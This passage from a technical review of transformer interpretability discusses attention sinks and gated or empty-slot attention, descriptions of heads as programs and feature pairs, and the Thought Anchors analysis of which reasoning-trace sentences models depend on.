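Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, confirmed that in most heads of four language models, more evenly spread attention makes the tokens' vectors more similar. A head could avoid this mixing by using a sink, but it could also make every token attend to itself. In Gemma 7B, 9.5% of heads put at least 40% of their attention weight on the current token.

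They argue that sinks are more common because they can be learned with smaller weights. In a simplified case with n tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, the combined magnitude of the query and key matrices must be proportional to √n for a sink and to n for self-attention. With 100 tokens, that is 10 against 100. Training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour the sink.

The third account treats sinks as a by-product of softmax. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which the network must output the average of the tokens so far when it meets a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax network that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at every position without a trigger. If the weight fell on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would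 have to be close to zero to produce an output of zero, and the network could not then compute their average at the trigger.

Ran-Milo also proved that the sink is unnecessary if the weights don't have to sum to 1. In ReLU attention, which replaces every negative score with zero, a head can give every token a weight of zero. As predicted, trained networks formed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks also did not form in language models with up to 1 billion parameters when unnormalised sigmoid attention replaced softmax.

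These accounts are largely compatible. Softmax explains why an idle head needs a sink, and the danger of excessive mixing may explain why so many heads are idle. The evidence counts against the idea that a good language model needs a sink token, because models with another way to switch heads off can do without one.

### Gates and empty slots

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch to models with 15 billion parameters. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

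gated output = output × sigmoid(x W)

Here x is the vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, and the multiplication is entry by entry. They compared several versions:

| Gate | Average gate value | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On each entry of a head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
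| On the value vectors instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can close. This pattern strongly supports the no-op account. The first gated version also predicted text better than the ungated model. Sun and colleagues found the same dependence on the current token in their 7-billion-parameter models. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the production model Qwen3-Next has adopted the gated design.

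Another remedy changes the softmax by adding an empty slot, with a learned score b and a value of zero:

weight of item j = exp(score of j) / (exp(b) + S), where S = sum of exp(score) over all real items

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a sigmoid gate equal to S / (S + exp(b)). If exp(b) is nine times S, the gate is 0.1, which has the same effect as giving a weight of 0.9 to a sink with a value of zero. The empty slot achieves this without using a real token. A simpler version fixes b at 0, and it cut the weight on the first token from 65% to 3.3% in results collected by the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

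Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured where attention weight goes in models with 350 million parameters. The ordinary model put 11% of its weight on the first token, whose value vectors were about a third of the usual length. In the model with an empty slot, the first token got 0.7% of the weight and had value vectors of normal length, while the slot got 53%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has such a slot, puts 34–48% of its weight there.

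Gates don't always remove sinks. The small training runs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) were inconclusive. The average weight on sinks fell from 0.316 to 0.261 with a gate, but it ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across the ungated runs alone. The gates had not learned to close, so the heads still needed a sink for their weight. In the image networks of Fesser and colleagues, gating eliminated the no-op sinks but raised the number of sinks that add a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

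Attention maps can also mislead in a model without sinks. A gated head's weights still sum to 1, and they may be concentrated on a relevant word while the gate is almost closed, so readers have to multiply each contribution by the gate. A head with an empty slot is easier to interpret, because the slot's weight directly shows how far the head is switched off.

Deleting sinks from an existing model's attention map can mislead too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, in which some parts of the image act as sinks. Earlier methods treated the weight on these sinks as misplaced and moved it to the rest of the image. But when the researchers removed an image sink from models with full attention, its weight returned to the sink in the text instead of moving to the object the question was about. The answers stayed nearly the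 same even though the attention map changed.

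## Describing language-model heads with programs and features

Attention weights and value vectors together show what a head passes on, but not why it attends to one token instead of another. Researchers have recently tried to explain this by writing a program that produces the head's attention pattern, or by splitting the score behind an attention weight into contributions from recognisable concepts, such as "name of an aunt".

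### Induction heads

Induction, a pattern that many language models learn, is a good test case for both programs and features. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An induction head produces this kind of repetition by attending to whatever followed the current token earlier in the text and copying it.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks. It takes two heads:

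1. In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token. The vector at "Sally" then also records that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this record. The head attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output.

If the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. To test the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually go together could not help with random tokens.

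### Heads as Python programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Each function receives only the text and has to return the head's full grid of attention weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on simple stories and record the head's attention weights.
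2. Put the largest 2.5% of the weights into a prompt and ask Claude for a function that reproduces the pattern.
3. Score the function, show Claude its best and worst examples, and ask for a revision.
4. Keep whichever version scores better on held-out text.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real weights A and the program's weights P, summed over all pairs of positions:

IoU = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

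Suppose a head's weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first token. The smaller of the two weights at each token add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Because each row of weights sums to 1, an IoU of 0.70 means that the program places about 82% of the weight where the head does.

Hayes and colleagues then compared each head with all the programs written for its model, and kept the best fit. The table shows average scores:

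| Average IoU | GPT-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Program written for that head | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Best program for any head | 0.61 | 0.67 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives higher averages for the best programs: 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head in 99.9% of cases. Claude was evidently not very good at describing a head from that head's own data, and much of the success came from searching a large collection of programs for one that fitted.

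In the abstract, Hayes and colleagues report fewer than 1,000 programs in this collection for the three models other than BERT, but in the method section they count 1,664, one for each head in all four models. They don't explain the difference, though the smaller number may include only programs that were the best fit for some head.

A program can also have a high IoU and still miss the most important part of a head's behaviour. Many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token. If a head puts all its weight on the start marker at 98 of 100 positions and does something useful at the other two, a program that always chooses the start marker would have an IoU of 0.96 and miss the useful behaviour. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which mostly attends to the start marker, could easily get such a description.

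### Replacing heads with their programs

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs preserve what the heads do by replacing the attention weights with the programs' output and leaving the value vectors unchanged. They started with the heads whose programs fit best. Replacing 25% of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

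As a control, they gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads changed. So the choice of program matters, but this control is severe because a wrong program can move a sink's attention weight onto tokens with large value vectors.

Setting the heads' output to zero is a better comparison. Replacing heads with programs did less damage than zeroing them in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks that the model did not need.

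The same problem affects the results on six question-answering benchmarks, where models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced. Deleting the heads instead preserved almost as much accuracy in GPT-2 until about half of them were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were. For these two models, the benchmark results measure how many heads are dispensable more than how well the programs work. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that some programs capture useful behaviour.

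### One pattern, several possible causes

A program for an induction head might find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Even if this program reproduced every attention weight, it would not show how the model computes them. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model whose running vectors contain position information could use a second method, working out the position after the earlier occurrence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a third variant, in which the induction head's queries, keys and values depended mainly on a feed-forward network, although an induction head does not need one.

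Replacing the head with a program cannot distinguish these mechanisms, but disabling the previous-token head in an earlier layer could. An induction head that relies on that head would then no longer attend to the right position. The program's attention pattern would stay the same, because the program computes it from the text alone.

### Recovering a program from the weights

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from the model's weights instead of its attention patterns. They translate a small transformer into a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward networks. The translation is exact if the normalisation steps can be replaced with linear ones. They then remove parts of the program and check whether its predictions still match the model's.

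From a transformer trained to copy strings without repeated tokens, they recovered a program that amounts to this:

1. At every position, store the previous token.
2. Find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and fetch the token there.
3. Output the fetched token, or the end marker if nothing else stands out.

If the string is "c a b" and the model has just written "a", line 2 fetches "b" because line 1 has stored "a" at the position of "b". This is the induction mechanism of Elhage and colleagues, but an automatic procedure found it. Unlike a Python function fitted to one head, the program includes the earlier step that makes the match possible.

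For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. Huang and colleagues accept a program if its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs, so it can still differ from the model on the rest.

They trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For models that could also handle inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, the method recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on the six tasks and languages for which no model generalised to the longer inputs.

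Huang and colleagues see these six failures as a sign that the models had not learned a short program. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the method can also miss a program that exists. For example, it worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep, but not for three, where it could not make the normalisation linear. It is still unknown whether full-sized language models contain short programs for particular tasks.

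### Splitting an attention score into features

The second approach describes a head through features, which are directions in the model's vectors that often correspond to recognisable concepts. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly.

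Let x be the running vector at the query position and y the one at the key position. The autoencoder gives

x = Σ a(i) × f(i) + r

y = Σ b(j) × f(j) + s

Here f(i) is the direction of feature i, and a(i) and b(i) are its activations at the two positions. The remainders r and s contain a constant and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If Q and K are the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of its query vectors, the attention score before softmax is

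score = (Qx) · (Ky) / √d

Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ Σ a(i) × b(j) × w(i, j) + terms containing r or s

w(i, j) = (Q f(i)) · (K f(j)) / √d

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same double sum and notes that w(i, j) depends only on the model's weights. This term measures how strongly the head could connect two features, while the activations determine how much that connection matters in a particular text.

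In this invented example, an "Aunt" feature has activation 2 at the query position. Its w is 0.5 with the feature "name" and 1 with "name of an aunt or uncle". The text contains two names, Sally (an aunt) and Tom (a friend).

| Feature pair | Score for "Sally" | Score for "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" and "name" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 |
| "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle" | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
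| Total | 7 | 3 |

Softmax gives "Sally" about 55 times as much weight as "Tom", because exp(7 − 3) ≈ 55. The first pair helps explain why the head attends to names at all, but it does not favour Sally over Tom. Explaining one attention weight therefore requires comparing the scores of competing positions.

### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used this split to write rules for heads in GPT-2-small. They trained an autoencoder on each head's output and looked for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so they narrowed the search to 10,000 pairs for each output feature.

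Under the simplest rules, an output feature becomes active when one feature follows another, such as "then" somewhere after "If". About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the output features well. Other rules describe what suppresses a feature. One output feature, for example, is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If the text also contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and the feature stays inactive.

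Someone looking only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception. More than a quarter of features in the first layer had such a suppressing rule. To test these rules, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the suppressing word to the beginning of texts. The output feature became weaker as they added more copies.

The rules worked less well in later layers. They also assume that only one feature matters at each position, and that this feature both attracts the head's attention and supplies the content it copies. An induction head violates the second assumption, because the feature "the previous token was Aunt" attracts its attention but it copies "Sally". The evaluation was fairly easy, because it compared the strongest examples of a feature with random texts and included few near misses.

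Recovered programs can also express induction more compactly than rules can. A list of rules over individual tokens needs a separate entry for "Aunt Sally … Aunt", another for "Uncle Bob … Uncle", and so on. The recovered program covers all of them with one test of whether two tokens are equal. But Friedman and colleagues could apply their method to a language model trained on ordinary text, whereas Huang and colleagues worked with small models trained on one task each.

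### Why "Aunt" leads to "Sally"

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another, and eventually the output, on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) while holding the attention weights fixed. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph showed that the model said "Sally" because of the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. They wrote that this limitation made many graphs "essentially useless".

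Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. For every link between features in neighbouring layers, they first calculate how much each head contributes:

contribution of head h = attention weight × activation of source × activation of target × match(h)

Here match(h) measures how closely the source feature, after passing through the head's value and output matrices, points in the direction of the target feature. The next step splits the attention scores of the most important heads into feature pairs.

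In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this revealed two steps. In the first step, most of the important links from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" run through one group of heads. These heads connect a "first name" feature in the query with a "title preceding name" feature in the key, and pass on the information that the name belongs to an aunt. In the second, another group attends from the later "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because Sally is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

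So the model follows the two-step outline of an induction head, but its attention depends on both meaning and identical tokens. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the role of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

To test the second step, they chose the 3–10% of heads that contributed most to the link between "Sally" and the later "Aunt". They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only when computing those heads' attention scores. The value vectors still contained "Sally", so the heads could have copied it by attending there. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

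This is good evidence that the features direct the attention needed for the repetition. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensated for the change. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

A single attention weight can also have several independent causes. When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". Part of the attention score comes from "Mary" matching "token after Mary", and part from "name of aunt or uncle" being active at both positions. A program with the rule "attend to the token after the earlier Mary" would describe the result correctly but leave out the second cause.

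Some attention patterns would be difficult to write as a short program. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Python code that reproduced these patterns from the text alone would need a list of which colours go with which things. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

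### What the features leave out

A feature-based explanation of an attention score can only be as complete as the reconstructions of the query and key it uses, and the errors in the two reconstructions compound. Suppose features account for 80% of both the query and the key, and each remainder is the missing 20%, pointing in the same direction as the full vector. Pairs of features then explain 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score, and the other 36% involves at least one remainder. In practice, the remainders may point in different directions and change the score by much more or less than 36%.

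Kamath and colleagues partly explained how Claude answers a multiple-choice question. They found that certain heads attend to an option because of "correct answer" features. They could not trace how those features arise, because reconstruction errors, the unexplained parts of the vectors, obscured the features' inputs from other tokens.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related kind of feature, which reproduces the output of feed-forward networks. In Qwen3-8B-Base, these features left 27% of the variation in the outputs unexplained, and about 62% of the input tokens' influence on the model's answer ran entirely through features. Kamath and colleagues' running-vector features may have larger or smaller errors, but these figures show that a large part of a modern model's computation can still fall outside the features.

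Researchers can more directly measure what an account of attention leaves out. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. The researchers compared how queries interact with matching and non-matching keys, without using an autoencoder, and found five directions that represent five categories.

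Swapping these parts of the keys between a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other far more than swapping random directions did. But some attention did not move, so the category explained only part of the attention. Researchers must also choose in advance which feature to look for, so the method can show that something is missing but not what it is.

Another difficulty is that a single link between two features often runs through dozens of attention components. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to simplify the model itself by retraining GPT-2 to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping its loss close to the original 3.48. The retrained model had a loss of about 3.50 and used only 0.22% of its possible connections.

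After retraining, far fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter when repeating a string of letters, and these heads showed a clear induction pattern. This makes the retrained model easier to interpret, but the original GPT-2 may use many more heads for the same task or do it differently.

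## Which sentences a reasoning model attends to and depends on

Kamath and colleagues explained why one word in a twelve-word prompt attends to another. A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens before its answer, so an account of every link between them would be far too long to read. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore treated each sentence of the reasoning trace as one step and looked for the sentences that most affect what follows, which they call thought anchors.

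Researchers have measured a sentence's influence in three ways, by having the model replace it, by finding which sentences certain attention heads concentrate on, and by blocking attention to it. The first two methods both pick out sentences in which the model plans or reconsiders. But the measures agree only weakly about individual sentences.

### Twenty traces

The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and picked ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each of those ten, they took one trace with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

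GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Four types made up 82% of them:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 32.7% | 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 |
| Recalled fact | 20.1% | A hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits |
| Plan | 15.5% | Convert the number to decimal |
| Doubt | 14.0% | Wait, is that always the case? |

Doubts include backtracking, in which the model returns to an earlier conclusion.

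### Resampling a sentence

A simple way to measure a sentence's influence is to make the model answer just before and just after it, then compare the answers. Calculations matter most by this measure, but it can understate the influence of planning. If the model always performs a decisive calculation near the end of its trace, it will answer wrongly when interrupted earlier, however good its plan is, and the measure will attribute the whole improvement to the calculation.

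Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence S, let the model write the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before S and let the model finish 100 times from there. Each time, it writes a new sentence in place of S.
3. Discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as S. A separate model turns sentences into vectors for this comparison, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8.
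4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets have the same proportions of each answer:

importance of S = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all answers a

Here p(a) is the share of continuations without S that give answer a, and q(a) is the share with S. An invented example with one right and one wrong answer shows why the third step matters:

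| Continuations | Number | Right answers | Importance of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 100 | 80 | – |
| Without S, all | 100 | 58 | 0.13 |
| Without S, similar replacement | 60 | 48 | – |
| Without S, different replacement | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |

In 60 continuations, the model simply rephrased S. Including them would hide most of its effect.

Bogdan and colleagues call this measure counterfactual importance. Sentences that express plans or doubts scored higher on it than sentences that state facts or do calculations. The estimates are less reliable when few replacements differ in meaning, which is more common for calculations because the preceding text often determines them. This unreliability probably doesn't explain the low scores for calculations, since chance differences between two small samples tend to raise the KL divergence.

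The same continuations can show how S affects a particular later sentence. The effect is the probability that a sentence with that meaning appears when S is present, minus the probability when the model replaces S. A sentence can shape much of a trace without improving it. For example, one problem asked how many more 4s than 8s it takes to print the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model calculated 187 − 98 = 89 and remarked that this seemed quite a large difference. The remark raised the probability of each of five later checks by 0.25–0.32, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer. The correct difference is 90, because there are 188 fours.

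Resampling takes a lot of compute because an average trace requires about 14,400 continuations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes on a model's internal vectors can predict which sentences are important. Using these probes would take much less compute than resampling.

### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

To find out which sentences receive the most attention, Bogdan and colleagues reduced each head's grid of attention weights to one row and one column per sentence. Each entry is the average weight over all pairs of tokens from two sentences. For example, if both sentences have two tokens and the four weights between them are 0.10, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, the entry is 0.05. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from sentences at least four sentences later.

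Some heads spread their attention evenly, while others return to a handful of sentences throughout the trace. Kurtosis measures this difference:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean score) / standard deviation)⁴

The fourth power makes a few extreme scores count heavily. If one of 20 sentences has a high score and the other 19 share the same low score, the kurtosis is about 18. If ten sentences share a high score and ten share a low one, it is 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, which are most common in the later layers of this model.

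Kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution, not the amount of attention. In the example with one high score, kurtosis would be 18 whether that score was two or a hundred times the others. A head could therefore put nearly all its weight on an attention sink at the start of the prompt and still qualify because of how it divides the rest. The scores also leave out the value vectors.

The heads behave fairly consistently across problems. When Bogdan and colleagues computed kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems, the two sets of values correlated at 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. It may come from features of a sentence that affect every head.

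Sentence length could be one of these. If a head puts a weight of 0.1 on a single token and none on the rest of the sentence, a five-token sentence averages 0.02 and a 25-token sentence averages 0.004. Averaging would therefore favour short remarks such as "Wait, is that always the case?" over long calculations.

The 16 receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and little to calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern in both attention and resampling. However, Bogdan and colleagues used 64 heads for this model because 64 gave clearer differences between the sentence types, which makes the attention result a little less convincing as a replication.

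They also ran the 14-billion-parameter model's traces through Qwen-14B, the base model without the reasoning training. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. This suggested that training for reasoning had made these heads focus more on those sentences, but the Llama model showed no such difference from its own base model.

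### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether later sentences depend on the sentences they attend to by applying attention knockout to whole sentences. They ran the model on the finished trace twice, once normally and once with every later token blocked from attending to sentence S in all layers and heads. They measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later token, again with the KL divergence, then averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence.

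Blocking attention to S measures its effect on a fixed text, whereas resampling also captures changes in what the model goes on to write. Bogdan and colleagues describe the effect measured by blocking as the direct effect of one sentence on another. It also includes some indirect effects, because the sentences in between can't attend to S either, and later sentences attend to their altered vectors.

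Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of a single token with a large divergence. If a sentence has two tokens with divergences of 0.01 and 1, the ordinary average is about 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. If a sentence depends on S only for one crucial number, the logarithm can hide much of that dependence. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the method's published code omits the logarithm specified in its paper. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the version without the logarithm did better on all four models.

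### How far the measures agree

The table shows rank correlations, averaged over traces:

| Comparison | Correlation | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | not given |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | not given |

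The resampling figures here concern a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer.

The correlations are positive in almost every trace, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 means that when we pick two sentences at random, the one with more attention also has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.34 raises this to about 62%. Correlations of this size can support a claim about averages, such as that plans tend to matter more than calculations, but not the claim that a particular sentence matters because receiver heads attend to it.

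Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocking and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Noise does weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.40. Even then, most of the variation in one measure would be unrelated to the other.

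Some of the agreement may also come from distance, because a sentence probably affects its neighbours most by either measure. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides some evidence that this is a serious problem. It applied the blocking method to traces from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B and compared the scores with annotated links between reasoning steps. On both competition mathematics and science questions, the scores predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest steps did.

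These links record which earlier steps a step appears to build on, and the model's own computation may not follow them. Wei and colleagues used a test that doesn't rely on annotations. They divided traces into paragraphs and ranked the earlier paragraphs by their importance for each later one. They then deleted the top-ranked ones and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. For this comparison, they used a version of the method of Bogdan and colleagues that deletes text instead of blocking attention to it. Their own method, AttriCoT, scores a paragraph by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the text that follows. These are the results on GSM8K for the same 14-billion-parameter model, where higher is better:

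| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 216.7 |
| Method of Bogdan and colleagues, without the logarithm | 181.8 |
| Method of Bogdan and colleagues, with the logarithm | 169.5 |
| Asking a language model for a ranking (best version) | 153.5 |
| Setting attention weights to zero in one layer (best version) | 111.4 |

AttriCoT had an advantage because it scores paragraphs by almost the same quantity that the test measures. Bogdan and colleagues' method came second on most models and datasets, so it finds text that the model's later predictions depend on. This is compatible with the result in *ReasoningFlow*, because a model's predictions can depend heavily on nearby text that plays little part in the argument. Changing attention in a single layer did poorly, which suggests that no single layer's attention weights capture what a paragraph contributes.

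### Disabling the receiver heads

If receiver heads are important for reasoning, disabling them should reduce the model's performance more than disabling other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 MATH problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they disabled equal numbers of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
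|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference, but at 512 heads the gap between the two groups was significant (p = 0.02). Bogdan and colleagues suggest that so many heads must be disabled because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct its errors.

This is modest evidence that receiver heads matter. Disabling 512 of them lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, but disabling 512 other heads lowered it by 26.8, so nearly three quarters of the drop was not specific to receiver heads. The experiment also disabled more than a quarter of all heads, while the sentence scores came from only 16. A more specific test would block just those 16 heads from attending to the sentences they normally attend to most.

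A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, remeasured sentence importance after disabling receiver heads. The importance of plans doubled and that of calculations fell, but the test used only one problem and 12 continuations, so the result could easily be noise. Disabling the receiver heads of another model, Qwen3-14B, had no significant effect.

### Counting the bits of 66666

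Bogdan and colleagues applied all three methods to one trace. The problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and we drop the leading zero, so the right answer is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19. The tempting answer is 5 × 4 = 20, which counts the leading zero.

| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
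| 8 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | This needs checking, as a leading zero might affect the count |
| 13 | An alternative is to convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there |
| 32 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 41 | That number takes 19 bits |
| 43–44 | 19 conflicts with the earlier answer |
| 46 | The calculation needs checking |
| 59 | It seems correct |
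| 65 | Why is there a difference? |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros don't count |

In the resampled continuations, the share of right answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues print five of the sentences the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In two of them, the model began converting the number, once to decimal and once "step by step", and went on to reach the right answer. In another, it noted that 6 is 0110 in binary but went on to give a wrong answer, even though the leading zero in 0110 is the reason 20 is wrong.

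Forcing an immediate answer misses this turning point. At sentence 13, the model has announced the conversion but not yet carried it out.

The receiver heads' attention peaked at sentences that begin a piece of work or state its result. Bogdan and colleagues used these peaks to divide the trace into chunks where the model converts the number, counts the bits, identifies the conflict, rechecks its work and explains the difference.

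Blocking suggested how some of these sentences are connected. Blocking sentence 12 strongly affected sentences 43 and 66, and blocking sentence 43 strongly affected sentence 65. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this as a self-correction pattern, in which a doubtful answer leads to a conflict and then to an explanation. Blocking sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affected sentences 46 and 59, where the model rechecks and confirms that value.

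This interpretation fits the text well. Sentence 12 had already mentioned leading zeros, so the idea in sentence 66 may have come from there. But the trace contains 2,701 pairs of sentences up to the point where the model settled on its answer, and a few sensible links would be easy to find among so many. The correction was also less orderly than the pattern suggests, since the model returned to 20 bits in sentence 68 and the answer was still unresolved in sentence 71.

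### Position and unnatural states

A sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives. As the trace grows, each later token divides its attention among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, two prominent sentences early in a trace could each receive half of the attention, while ten prominent sentences later on would each receive a tenth. But tokens also attend more to recent text, which raises the scores of late sentences because the tokens that follow them are all nearby.

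There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. In exploratory checks, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position had invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences. Part of the difference between plans and calculations could therefore be due to where they tend to occur.

Blocking has a different weakness, which is that the model must process text referring to a sentence it can no longer attend to. This never happens in normal use, so some of the measured change may be a reaction to the gap rather than a loss of information the model needed. Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes every continuation itself. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two methods for this reason, but a correlation of 0.20 is only limited reassurance.

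### Ideas that return and influence that spreads

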